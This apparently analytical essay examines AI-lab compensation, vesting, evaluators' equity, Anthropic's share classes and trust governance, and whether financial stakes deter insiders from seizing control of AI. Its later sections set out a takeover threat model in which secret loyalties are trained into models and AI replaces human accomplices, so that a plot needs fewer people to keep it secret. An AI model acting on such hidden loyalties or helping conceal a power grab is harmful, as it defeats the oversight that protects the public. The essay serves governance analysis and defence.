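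The same data put the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers at only 0.8 years, but rapid hiring could explain this. Its research staff had grown by about 150%. If that growth happened within a year, at least three-fifths of the researchers had been there for less than a year, so the median would have been below one year even if nobody had left. The investment firm SignalFire, which 钟 cites, found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI, which is a better sign of Anthropic's position in the competition for staff.

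### Shorter waits and more frequent sales

In August 2025, OpenAI responded to Meta by giving some top researchers and engineers one-time bonuses, a few worth millions of dollars (HR Grapevine, 2025). It also changed how quickly new employees earn their shares.

Most start-ups make new employees wait a year before any shares vest. Typically, a quarter of a four-year grant vests then and the rest vests in instalments. OpenAI cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and abolished it that December, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Musk's xAI had shortened its wait that summer. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, doubted that most start-ups would copy OpenAI.

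Suppose a new engineer receives $4 million of shares over four years, the share price stays the same, and the shares vest monthly after any initial wait.

| Months worked | Vested with a one-year wait | Vested without a wait | Unvested with the wait | Unvested without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | nothing | $500,000 | $4 million | $3.5 million |
| 11 | nothing | $917,000 | $4 million | $3.1 million |
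| 12 | $1 million | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| 24 | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |

The two grants differ only in the first year. Someone in her eleventh month gets $1 million for working one more month if her grant has the wait, but only about $83,000 if it doesn't, so a rival can hire her away for much less when there is no wait.

OpenAI's applications chief, Fidji Simo, told staff that the change would encourage new employees to take risks without fear of losing their first shares. Those risks could include objecting to a release. Under the old terms, an engineer fired for speaking up in her eleventh month would lose $917,000 in shares for work she had already done. Under the new terms, she would keep them. Removing the wait for first shares makes it harder for the company to stop new staff from leaving or speaking up.

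The figures for unvested shares overstate what an employee would lose if she were dismissed, since those shares are pay for work she has not yet done. If another company would pay her $1 million a year for the next three years, losing $3 million of unvested shares costs her almost nothing. She would lose more if the share price had risen. If it had tripled by her first anniversary, her unvested shares would be worth $9 million and a new job at the old rate would pay only $3 million over the same period, so leaving would cost her $6 million.

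That gain from a rising share price keeps people at a successful company, and Meta offered to replace it. A bidding war can therefore weaken both effects of unvested equity, because an employee with a generous outside offer has less reason to stay and less reason to fear being fired. Serious misconduct is an exception, because a rival might overlook an argument with a manager but would presumably not hire someone caught training a model to obey them.

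Tender offers let employees sell shares that have already vested. After four years, the engineer would own $4 million of shares outright if she had sold none. If she sold everything as soon as she could under a two-year holding rule like the one in OpenAI's October 2025 sale, she would still have $2 million of stock, assuming the two years began when each share vested. With frequent sales and no holding rule, she could have almost none.

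In 2026, companies were raising pay, organising share sales and losing people to rivals at the same time. That year's departures therefore cannot show whether share sales do more to keep employees, who want to be there for the next sale, or to let them afford to leave.

Founders have been leaving too. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines in July 2026, a year after investors had put $2 billion into it, and rejoined OpenAI. *AI startup founders are in flux* (Axios, 2026) refers to Axios' earlier suggestion that investors demand stricter terms to keep founders in place. Investors would be demanding those terms while larger companies competed to make leaving easier.

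### What a refusal shows

A person who turns down $1 billion may care about something other than money, or may expect to make more from a stake in another company. Investors valued Thinking Machines at about $12 billion in the summer of 2025. Suppose a co-founder owned 5% of it, worth $600 million, and thought the company had a one-in-five chance of growing to $120 billion and would otherwise be worthless. Ignoring dilution, the expected value of his stake would be $1.2 billion, so if he valued every dollar equally, he would refuse the $1 billion on financial grounds alone.

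People who stayed at Anthropic made a similar bet and did well. Investors valued the company at $183 billion in September 2025, and by July 2026 private trades implied a value of $1.2 trillion. Someone with $20 million of its shares in September would have had about $130 million by July, again ignoring dilution, so she could have turned down a very large offer from Meta and ended up richer. Nobody knew that in 2025, but people inside the company were better placed than most to guess it.

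Other refusals seem to have been about the work. Outlook Business' *Mira Murati's AI Start-Up TML's Researchers Reject Meta's $1 Billion Job Offer* reports that people at Thinking Machines doubted Meta's leadership and vision. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that researchers also care about access to computing power and influence over what gets built. Weng said that being a co-founder was damaging her health and that she wanted a more focused position. She reportedly went to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better ones. Many researchers would consider that the most important project in the field, so it is hard to tell how much her health, the subject and the employer each mattered.

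A person's motive for refusing an offer matters more to the condition for deterrence than the refusal itself. A researcher who turns down Meta because she thinks its approach is dangerous probably has a conscience that would also stop her from seizing control, which makes c large. A founder who turns it down because he wants to decide how AGI develops has a large G, and no salary would change that. The researcher is safer than the average colleague, while the founder may be more dangerous, even though both give up the same billion.

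The explanations would be easier to tell apart if researchers had to give up influence as well as money. Jacob Coxon gave up both when he forfeited his equity to leave Anthropic and warn about racing. Tulloch's moves are much harder to interpret. If he did go to Anthropic, he joined a leading laboratory that was reportedly also the best payer in the industry, about two months before its listing, so his choice fits every explanation.

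### Staff who care about the mission

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, a 2005 article by the economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak, explains why an employer would want workers who care about its mission. In their model, a worker's effort raises the chance that a project succeeds. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus for success. Some workers also value success for its own sake, if they share the employer's mission.

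In the simplest version, where no other employer is bidding, the best bonus is half the difference between what success is worth to the employer and what it is worth to the worker. Suppose success is worth $8 million to the employer, and each $1 million the worker stands to gain raises the chance of success by ten percentage points. A worker who cares only about money gets a $4 million bonus and succeeds 40% of the time. A worker who values success at $4 million for its own sake gets a bonus of only $2 million, but she stands to gain $6 million in total and succeeds 60% of the time.

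In this model, competition matches workers with employers whose mission they share, because they would need extra money to move elsewhere. The drawback, Besley and Ghatak point out, is that motivated workers may resist an employer who changes the mission. At an AI company, that resistance could be valuable. A chief executive who wanted the AI to serve him personally would need help from people who had joined for a different reason, and higher bonuses might not win them over. But staff who identify the mission with a particular leader may resist the board instead, as some of OpenAI's staff may have done in November 2023.

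Money can also weaken existing motives. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini divided 160 students at the University of Haifa into four groups and paid them all a fixed fee to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. They promised three of the groups an additional payment for each correct answer. Students with no extra payment averaged about 28 correct answers. Those promised a tenth of a shekel, a few American cents, averaged 23, while those promised one or three shekels averaged about 34.

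In a second experiment, school pupils worked in pairs, collecting for charity door to door. Unpaid pairs collected the most, 239 shekels on average. Pairs promised 1% of what they collected, which the experimenters paid separately, averaged 154 shekels, and pairs promised 10% averaged 219.

AI researchers do not receive token payments, so these results are no reason to expect Meta's recruits to work less hard. Gneezy and Rustichini's research on penalties is more relevant. In *A Fine Is a Price*, also published in 2000, they studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Lateness roughly doubled at those six, and it stayed high after the fine was dropped. Parents had apparently felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and then came to see the extra time as something they could buy. A clawback for breaking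 a safety rule could have the same effect on a wealthy executive, though losing $90 million would feel very different from paying a small day-care fine.

High pay also attracts people who do not care about the mission. Taking a badly paid job at a charity suggests that someone cares about its work. Taking a job at Anthropic is much weaker evidence of that, because it reportedly pays more than any other AI company. TNW noted the high pay after a source told Axios that Amodei was worried about people joining for the money, a complaint many people online found funny.

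Anthropic tries to find out by asking candidates. Mills reported that one had to say how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Another wrote on an anonymous forum that they had honestly said they wouldn't be happy, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like it. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, so most presumably know what to say. The question may still discourage a few people from applying, but Anthropic can't reliably tell from the answers which candidates are sincere.

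### Paying the people who judge whether a model is safe

The conflict between money and mission is strongest for employees who test new models and advise on whether to release them. Scholl (2024) pointed out in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* that nearly all of them own shares in their employer, and that those shares would probably fall if the company stopped building and releasing models. An evaluator with $5 million of shares would lose $500,000 if her warning delayed a product and the share price fell by a tenth. Scholl proposed paying evaluators the same amount in cash instead of shares.

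Cost is not a strong objection to paying the employees who judge risk in cash instead of equity. One commenter on Scholl's post estimated that replacing equity with cash for 1,000 mid-level employees would cost a company about $600 million a year, but few of those employees judge risk. At the same rate, the change would cost $30 million a year for 50 evaluators, less than Meta reportedly offered some individual researchers for a single year.

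A better objection is that shares make a warning more believable. When an evaluator with $5 million of stock tells her colleagues to stop, they can see that she is giving something up, and they are more likely to see her as one of them. An evaluator paid in cash might seem like an outsider with nothing to lose. Scholl replied that a company should act on the size of the risk, however much the person giving the warning stood to lose. The commenter agreed that this would be ideal but did not expect companies to behave that way. He still favoured cash, because he did not trust every evaluator to ignore her own shares.

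Some Anthropic employees have defended holding equity in the company. One said its value had almost no effect on his decisions, and that he did not remember thinking about it when he argued for something commercially costly. He thought his friends, his colleagues and his secure, respected job biased him far more. He had also legally pledged half of his shares to charity, and believed the good this money could do was worth the remaining risk. Another accepted that he had a conflict of interest, but wanted to keep the option of giving the money away, along with the security and freedom it would bring his family. He said he might give up the shares later.

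Critics answered that people do not notice everything that influences them, so an employee's memory of his own reasoning is poor evidence that money plays no part in it. They added that the danger will rarely be obvious. An evaluator who would give up $5 million to prevent a disaster might still talk herself into a favourable reading of an unclear test result. For the same reason, judges do not hear cases about companies whose shares they own, even if they feel sure they could be fair.

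The critics have the stronger argument about evaluators, though paying evaluators in cash would remove only part of the bias. If colleagues have pledged billions of dollars of shares to causes that an evaluator cares about, she has a reason to want a high share price however the company pays her. The point about friends and status is also plausible, but it is a reason to address those pressures too. Giving up equity would be a loss for an evaluator who would have donated it well, especially if the shares later rose sixfold. A company could make up for some of that loss by paying evaluators more.

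Cash also has a disadvantage that the debate mostly overlooked. Evaluators are among the people best placed to hide a model's secret loyalty, and an evaluator paid only in cash has no shares to forfeit if she does. A company could instead place part of her pay with an outside trustee, which would release a fixed sum after several years unless an independent panel found that she had concealed a result. This would give her a financial reason to be honest whatever happened to the share price, since she would get the money even if her warning ruined the company.

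None of this changes the incentives of whoever receives the warning. If a delayed release cut Anthropic's share price by a tenth, Amodei's stake would fall by about $2 billion, although he has promised to give most of it away.

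## Anthropic's listing: votes without money and trustees without shares

An Anthropic evaluator who warns against a release has to persuade the company's executives, who answer to its board. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it also changed who elects that board. The new structure separates control from money. The founders' deciding vote carries no claim on profits, and the trustees who elect most of the directors own no shares.

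When its offering closed, Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares. That was about 8.4% of the company, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Investors could buy only Class A shares, one of five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
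| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's Class A shares together never carry more than 49.9% of the general vote, however many the company issues, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders own more than a fifth of Class A, which adds about 11 percentage points to their vote and brings their total to about 61%. Without those points, they would still win every general vote on which they agree.

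### Who can overrule whom

The founders hold the Class F share through Founder LLC. Its seven members are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela (Anthropic's president), Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member. Any four members can decide how to cast the vote, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no majority agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as Class A. No founder therefore has the personal control that Musk has at SpaceX, and Dario Amodei could lose a vote to his colleagues.

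Founder LLC's votes decide three of the seven board seats. The trust fills the other four and can remove the people in them, according to Stokel-Walker. Before the listing, investors with preferred shares elected one director, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026). The founders now control that seat too.

The trust can choose four directors, a majority that is normally enough to dismiss a chief executive, but only if it has filled all four seats. In early October one was empty, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. The charter at that time let the chief executive break ties, so the vacancy gave Amodei the deciding vote whenever the two groups disagreed.

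According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trust can advise the company and replace directors but has no authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, an AI law specialist at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing explicit in the prospectus requiring management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. If trustees objected to a release, they might have to replace directors first, and the model could be in use by then.

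The founders cannot overrule the trust alone, but they can do it together with the employees, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The employees' Class E shares have no economic value, but they also hold other stock and options worth a reported $232 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). If the trustees threatened the share price, the staff would have much the same reason to back the founders that OpenAI's staff had for backing Altman in 2023. They would also have a formal vote, which OpenAI's staff lacked. But needing the staff's support also restrains the founders, because employees who joined for the mission might refuse to help remove a trust that had caught the founders breaking the company's safety commitments.

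The founders' share lapses once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Until then, the remaining founders control the full 50.1%, so if four left, two of the remaining three could decide the vote. The trust's share has no expiry date. After the founders' share lapsed, ordinary shareholders would elect three directors and the trust would still elect four. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point, but he thinks the founders will largely run it until then, for an indefinite period.

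It is harder to tell who could abolish the trust. Before the listing, converting its special share into ordinary stock required consent from the trust and from large majorities of several classes of shareholders. The trust's governing agreement is not public, but loops presumes that it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that changing the structure would take substantial agreement among several parties.

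### Founders who can ignore their shareholders

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cites two people as saying that the founders' extra votes were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders' pressure. Suppose Amodei delays a model by six months because an evaluator has found a dangerous flaw, and the share price falls by a third. At an ordinary company, angry shareholders could vote out the directors, or a rival could buy a majority of the shares at the lower price and release the model itself. Neither can happen at Anthropic while the founders agree.

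There is a reasonable case for ignoring short-term prices. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. That fall of about a fifth is a poor guide to whether the company is testing its models properly.

But shareholders also punish carelessness and self-dealing. If a founder released an unsafe model and it caused a disaster, the share price would collapse, and ordinary shareholders might replace him before he could do it again. The Class F share would protect him from them even then. It lets the founders be more or less careful than the market would like. Anyone who buys Class A shares has to trust the prospectus's claim that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

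Technology companies with such structures have, on average, done well for investors. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida whom Lichtenberg cites, found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. But the founders of the most promising companies can most easily demand extra votes, so the votes may not be what raised the returns. Similarly, founder control may not be what made Wasserman's founder-controlled start-ups worth less. Three years of share prices also can't show whether founders used their freedom to be careful.

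Even with the Class F share, the founders still need money for the company. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion on hand before the listing. The offering raised more than $80 billion, and the company will have to earn or raise the rest. Issuing new shares can't dilute the founders' vote, but when the share price is low, the company must sell more of them to raise the same amount. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI, and it rules out most kinds of slowdown unless the whole industry joins in. Founders who can't be voted out may therefore still hurry for fear of losing to OpenAI.

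### Trustees with nothing to gain

The trustees are supposed to judge matters that the founders cannot judge fairly. A trustee who owned Anthropic stock would have the same conflict as an evaluator paid in shares, since choosing a cautious director could cost her money. Without shares, she can consider the danger to the public without thinking about her savings. The outside directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 also held no equity. Altman was reinstated, but the dismissal showed that overseers without shares will sometimes act against a chief executive whom investors want to keep.

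A trustee with no shares also gains no money by intervening. Confronting the founders of a $1.5 trillion company could take months of her time and make enemies, while few people would blame her for approving another respectable director. Shares would give her a reason to pay attention, but mostly to the share price. Her reputation might be a better motive. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined the trust in June 2026 and presumably does not want to be remembered for missing a catastrophe. But a respected person can also protect her reputation by avoiding public fights, especially if the danger is uncertain.

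Even determined trustees would probably not discover that someone inside the company had secretly trained a model to obey him, unless an employee told them. Lichtenberg lists the other trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty in late October. They have a lot of experience between them, but none is known mainly for work on AI, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

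The founders also helped choose the first trustees. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about how independent the trustees are, and he called the selection "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trustees now elect their own successors, so the founders' influence over the trust should fade as people leave. But trustees serve one-year terms, so one who annoys her colleagues by objecting too often could soon lose her seat, even if the founders have no say in it.

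A trustee who owns no shares can still have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged well over $100 billion of stock to charity, and a trustee who works for a charity or a university might hope that some of it will go there. She would not get richer, but she would have a reason to want a high share price and the founders' goodwill. A public rule against donations to trustees' own institutions would remove most of this conflict of interest.

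These objections support giving the trustees better information and longer terms much more strongly than they support giving them shares, because trustees who profit from a release would, like the founders, have a motive to overlook its dangers.

### What a founder could lose

Each founder has pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to philanthropy. Canelakes reports that the prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and that the founders have not settled when they will give or to whom. According to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, a founder can remain a member of Founder LLC by retaining 2% or more of the Class A shares that he owned when the company listed. A founder could therefore give away 98% of those shares and keep a full say in the controlling vote. Amodei's stated reason for the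 pledge is that extreme concentration of wealth could break society. Giving the shares away would reduce that concentration, but it would not reduce the founders' power over the company.

It would also change how much the threat of forfeiture could restrain them. Each founder has about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Suppose control of AGI were worth $1 trillion to him, and he would certainly lose every share he still cared about keeping if he tried to seize it and failed. The table gives the chance of success below which the threat would deter him. The last column uses logarithmic utility and assumes that he has $100 million outside the company.

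| Shares he would mind losing | Value at $83 | Threshold if each dollar counts equally | Threshold with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 240 million | $19.9 billion | 2% | 58% |
| The fifth he has not pledged | $4.0 billion | 0.4% | 40% |
| The 2% that keeps him in Founder LLC | $0.4 billion | 0.04% | 17% |

These numbers measure the strength of a lever. They would be the same for anyone with 240 million shares, whatever their character, so they are not evidence of wrongdoing by the founders.

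As in Altman's case, the thresholds are probably too high because the founders presumably own most of their stock outright after about six years. Stopping a founder's pay would make little difference. Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). That is less than a thousandth of what his shares are worth.

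An attempt that relied on the controlling vote would be less tempting because it would need four founders. If they split the prize equally, success would leave each with $250 billion instead of $1 trillion, and the threshold if every dollar counts equally would rise from 2% to about 8%. Any of the four could also report the others. But a founder who secretly altered a model's training might not need the vote or his colleagues' help.

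### Does money promised to charity still restrain anyone?

If a founder cares about fighting malaria as much as other rich people care about their houses, losing the $16 billion he has pledged would hurt him almost as much as losing money he meant to keep. All 240 million shares would then count, and the first row would give his threshold. If he made the pledge mainly because people expected it of him, only the unpledged fifth would count.

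A founder who plans to give his money away has more reason to want another $980 billion than a selfish one does, because he could spend all of it on vaccines. A second $10 billion would add very little to his own comfort, but it might save nearly as many lives as the first. It is therefore more realistic to count each dollar he intends to donate equally, which brings his threshold closer to 2% than to 58%. But his conscience would probably rule out seizing power, unless he thought it would do more good than any donation.

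The pledges' revocability helps deterrence, because a founder who can still change his mind owns the shares and can lose them. Commentators treat it as a weakness, which it is for the charities. Once a founder has given his shares to a foundation, a court would find it hard to take them back to punish him. Giving them away early does more good but leaves him with less to lose. The threat would also weaken if a contract sent forfeited shares to charity, because he wanted to give most of them away anyway.

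About half of Anthropic's staff have joined a separate donation programme. The company adds three shares for every share that longer-serving employees pledge and one for every share that newer employees pledge. TechCrunch, which Canelakes cites, estimated that, at $95 a share, staff had pledged about $23 billion of stock and the company would add roughly $53 billion. At that ratio of 2.3 to 1, about two-thirds of the pledged stock must have come from longer-serving staff.

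Suppose the researcher pledges $30 million of her $90 million and the company adds another $90 million. If she then reports a scandal and the share price falls by a fifth, she loses $12 million of the stock she kept, and her chosen charities lose $24 million. The programme therefore gives an employee who cares about other people an additional reason not to report a scandal, and the same reason not to join a plot that could ruin the company.

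Anthropic has put a further 5% of its shares into a fund of its own. Its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). Founders who care about what the fund could do therefore have an unselfish reason to want a higher share price, although the Class F share was supposed to let them ignore the price.

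### When the shares can be sold

For now, most of this wealth has to stay in Anthropic's stock. Companies that go public usually require insiders to accept a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period, so that heavy selling does not depress the share price. For most Anthropic holders, the lock-up lasts up to 180 days, which would be until 17 May 2027, but it could end sooner once the company reports first-quarter results. The founders' lock-up can last up to 365 days, until 18 November 2027, or end sooner after third-quarter results, though they can sell some of their shares from around day 180.

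Other insiders could sell sooner. Directors and officers who are not founders, and current and former staff and consultants, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, according to MarketWatch. Those shares were worth about $26 billion at the offer price. Another 1.3 billion shares, including some Class N shares, leave lock-up in four batches between 15 December and 2 February. A further 1.7 billion follow after the company reports its 2026 results.

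A lock-up is much weaker than a clawback. A founder who broke the rules next spring could not sell most of his shares, but he would still own them. The lock-up does keep his fortune in shares, which would lose value in a scandal and which a court could easily find. It also delays his gifts to charity, as it has for many employees, who cannot donate most of their shares until the spring. Once it ends, he can sell the stock or give it away. By the end of 2027 a founder could have kept his promise in full, and he would then have about $4 billion of shares at the offer price and the same say in 50.1% of the votes.

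## When a leader no longer needs the staff

A founder with voting control still needs other people to carry out his decisions. If he wanted the company's model to obey him in secret, engineers would have to do the work and colleagues would have to overlook it, and any of them could refuse or tell someone. Pay can restrain these helpers even when it doesn't restrain him, because they would be risking their own shares to give someone else control.

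Suppose a leader asks the researcher with $90 million of unsold shares to help him. He promises to raise her wealth from $100 million to $1 billion if the plan works. If it fails, her wealth falls to $10 million. With logarithmic utility, a tenfold gain and a tenfold loss matter equally to her, so she needs better than even odds. She needed only a 20% chance when she was plotting for herself and the prize was $1 trillion. She also has to trust the leader, since nobody could make him pay once he controlled the AI. If she thinks there is only a 50% chance he would keep his word, and that he would otherwise leave her with her $100 million, she needs a two-in-three chance that the plan works.

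### How many people can keep a secret

A plan that needs many helpers is also likely to leak. If each person who knows about it has a 90% chance of keeping quiet, a plan that needs 20 people has only a 12% chance of staying secret (0.9^20), while one that needs three people has a 73% chance.

This assumes that people decide independently, but colleagues often share the same fears. Suppose that half the time everyone is convinced that a careless rival is about to build AGI, and nobody talks. The rest of the time, each person has an 80% chance of keeping quiet. Each person still keeps quiet 90% of the time overall, but a group of 20 now keeps the secret 51% of the time. The table compares this case with groups whose members decide independently.

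| People who know | Each 80% likely to keep quiet | Each 90% likely | Each 95% likely | 90% on average, with shared fears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| 3 | 51% | 73% | 86% | 76% |
| 20 | 1% | 12% | 36% | 51% |

Small changes in each person's willingness to talk can greatly change a large group's chance of keeping a secret. If big unsold stakes make staff a little more reluctant to cause a scandal, and raise each person's chance of staying silent from 90% to 95%, a 20-person plot is about three times as likely to stay secret. Whistleblower protection that lowered each person's chance of staying silent to 80% would leave the plot with about a 1% chance of staying secret.

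A founder's own shares restrain him more when he needs more help. If exposure always means failure, a plan's chance of success cannot exceed its chance of staying secret. A founder who stood to lose 240 million Anthropic shares and valued control at $1 trillion had a deterrence threshold of 58% with logarithmic utility. The threat of losing the shares would deter him from any plan that needed 20 independent helpers, but perhaps not from one that needed five or fewer. If he valued every dollar equally, his threshold would be only 2%, and the threat would deter him only if the plan needed at least 38 helpers.

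Coup plots often fail before they start. *Grand Extortion* (Collier and Hoeffler, 2006) uses a list of 336 reported plots against African governments between 1960 and 2001. Of these, 145 never got beyond planning, 109 led to failed coups and 82 succeeded. The list omits plots that were dropped without being discovered, and it may include some that governments invented to justify arrests.

### Rulers and their soldiers

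Rulers have long had to pay people who could remove them. *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) models a country run by a rich elite, whom the poorer majority would tax under democracy. The elite can hold off democracy only by building an army, which might then seize power. They can accept democracy and go without an army, pay soldiers enough to keep them loyal, or pay them little and risk a coup.

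A loyal soldier has to earn as much as he could expect from a coup. Let p be the chance that a coup succeeds, M his yearly income under military rule, A his yearly income as an ordinary worker in a democracy, and β the value today of a dollar he will receive next year. The lowest wage that prevents a coup is

w = β × (p × M + (1 − p) × A)

Suppose a soldier would earn $60,000 a year after a successful coup (M) and $10,000 as an ordinary worker (A), the coup has a 40% chance of success (p), and his discount factor (β) is 0.95. The elite must then pay him $28,500 a year to keep him from attempting one. In this model, a soldier whose coup fails becomes an ordinary worker, and the only deterrent is losing the high wage. A pay premium keeps an official from taking bribes in the same way.

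This arrangement fails when the government no longer needs the soldiers. Suppose the country becomes a democracy anyway and inherits the army. The voters have no use for soldiers whose job was to repress them and will disband the army as soon as they can. The soldiers know this, so they won't believe a promise of $28,500 a year. On the same figures, the new government would have to pay each soldier $380,000 in its first year to prevent a coup. It can raise at most $60,000 per soldier in taxes, so the army attempts a coup. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a foreign threat can make democracy safer, because soldiers can believe the promises of a government that still needs them for defence.

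The evidence on whether military spending prevents coups is mixed. The economist Gabriel Leon studied 153 countries between 1963 and 1999 and found that raising military spending by one standard deviation cut the chance of a coup in the following years from 18% to 8% in the average case (described in Econlib, 2016). Collier and Hoeffler found no significant effect worldwide, but in Africa, where coups were more common, higher spending did reduce the risk. African governments also tended to raise military budgets when the danger of a coup grew, while governments elsewhere cut them. Collier and Hoeffler compare the African pattern to a protection racket, in which the army threatens the government and the government pays.

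Other studies give less reason to trust pay. *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) tested 66 proposed causes of coups in 164 countries, using more than three million combinations of variables. The characteristics of the military, including measures that governments take to prevent coups, did not reliably predict them, though a cause can fail such a demanding test and still matter. Slow economic growth and earlier coups did predict new ones, and coups were rarer where property rights were secure. Gassebner and colleagues suggest that secure rights leave a new ruler with less to take, much as good courts seem to make control of a company less valuable.

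Goel and Nelson (2026), in *Does Military Spending Stabilize or Destabilize Governments?*, found that countries with bigger military budgets were more fragile between 2006 and 2023, although the relationship was not statistically significant in some periods. Fragility covers much more than coups, and governments may spend more on their armies because they are already in trouble.

None of these studies measures soldiers' pay directly. *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) points out that spending data do not separate wages from tanks. Military spending probably buys some loyalty where a coup is a serious possibility, but nobody seems to know how much of that effect comes from wages.

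### How far a company resembles an army

The model's point about promises applies well to a company. A chief executive who needs his researchers next year has a reason to keep granting them shares and to treat them decently. Once AI can do their jobs, he can dismiss them, and they lose their unvested shares. Employees who see this coming will value future grants less, so those grants will restrain them less. Unlike the soldiers, employees can ask a court to enforce their contracts, and they keep the shares they already own after they are dismissed, as long as their employer still has to obey courts.

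AI company employees can't betray their leaders in the same way soldiers can, which weakens the comparison. The elite pay soldiers so that the soldiers don't take power for themselves. Most employees of an AI company could not take control of it, but they can refuse to work, leave for a rival or report what they know.

The public should also be wary of copying the elite in the model, who pay soldiers well so that they stay loyal and help keep everyone else from voting. An AI company's overseers have to worry about staff who are too loyal to the chief executive, as OpenAI's board discovered when almost the whole staff threatened to leave. If the chief executive decides who receives or loses shares, higher pay may help him recruit accomplices. An independent board that controlled the awards could use the same money to discourage staff from helping him.

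### AI in place of accomplices

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups that advanced AI could remove much of a leader's need for human cooperation. Even dictators currently rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who sometimes refuse orders. A leader could replace them with AI systems loyal only to him.

A leader might make the staff unnecessary without intending to seize control. For example, an AI company could train its systems to follow any lawful instruction because managers thought further ethical limits would slow the work down. The systems would then carry out some orders that a conscientious engineer would refuse, and they could continue the work if staff went on strike.

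More capable AI could also make hidden loyalties easier to create. When the report came out in April 2025, building a hidden loyalty into a prominent model took so much technical work that somebody would probably have noticed. If AI did that work, there might be nobody left to notice, and systems with hidden loyalties could help build them into their successors.

Forethought also worries that a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. A chief executive might restrict access, citing security risks, and then have far better advice than the directors and officials who were supposed to check him. He could use that advantage to hide what he was doing, including any loyalties he had built into other systems.

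All three developments reduce the number of people who have to keep a secret. If that number falls from 20 to three, the chance that the plan stays secret in the simple example rises from 12% to 73%. If it falls to zero, no colleague can reveal the plan, and only an audit or a suspicious outsider can expose it.

Armies provide some evidence that having more machines per person does not make a takeover easier. Choulis and colleagues compared countries' numbers of armoured vehicles per soldier with their coup attempts between 1979 and 2019. The predicted chance of an attempt in a given year was 3.5% for an army with no armoured vehicles and 1.8% for one at the upper quartile of vehicles per soldier. They think plotters in mechanised armies are more afraid of a bloody fight with other units. But tanks have crews who can refuse to drive them, and different commanders control different tanks.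 The result is therefore less reassuring about an AI workforce controlled by one person than about AI systems controlled by many people.

Forethought's remedies would divide control over AI in a similar way. Companies would train systems to obey the law and to refuse to help create hidden loyalties, and independent auditors would look for existing ones. Security rules would bind senior executives as well as junior staff, and several separate groups would have access to the best systems. Governments would oversee the companies more closely and buy military AI from more than one supplier.

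A determined leader could undo some of this. Forethought replies that many people would seize power only if it were easy, so removing easy opportunities might prevent most attempts. Powerful people also have a reason to agree to such rules early, while none of them knows who will be able to take over.

### What AI companies still need people for

As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. The research share is harder to measure because companies can't count good ideas the way they count lines of code. People still choose projects, judge unclear results, negotiate with suppliers, answer to regulators and keep data centres running.

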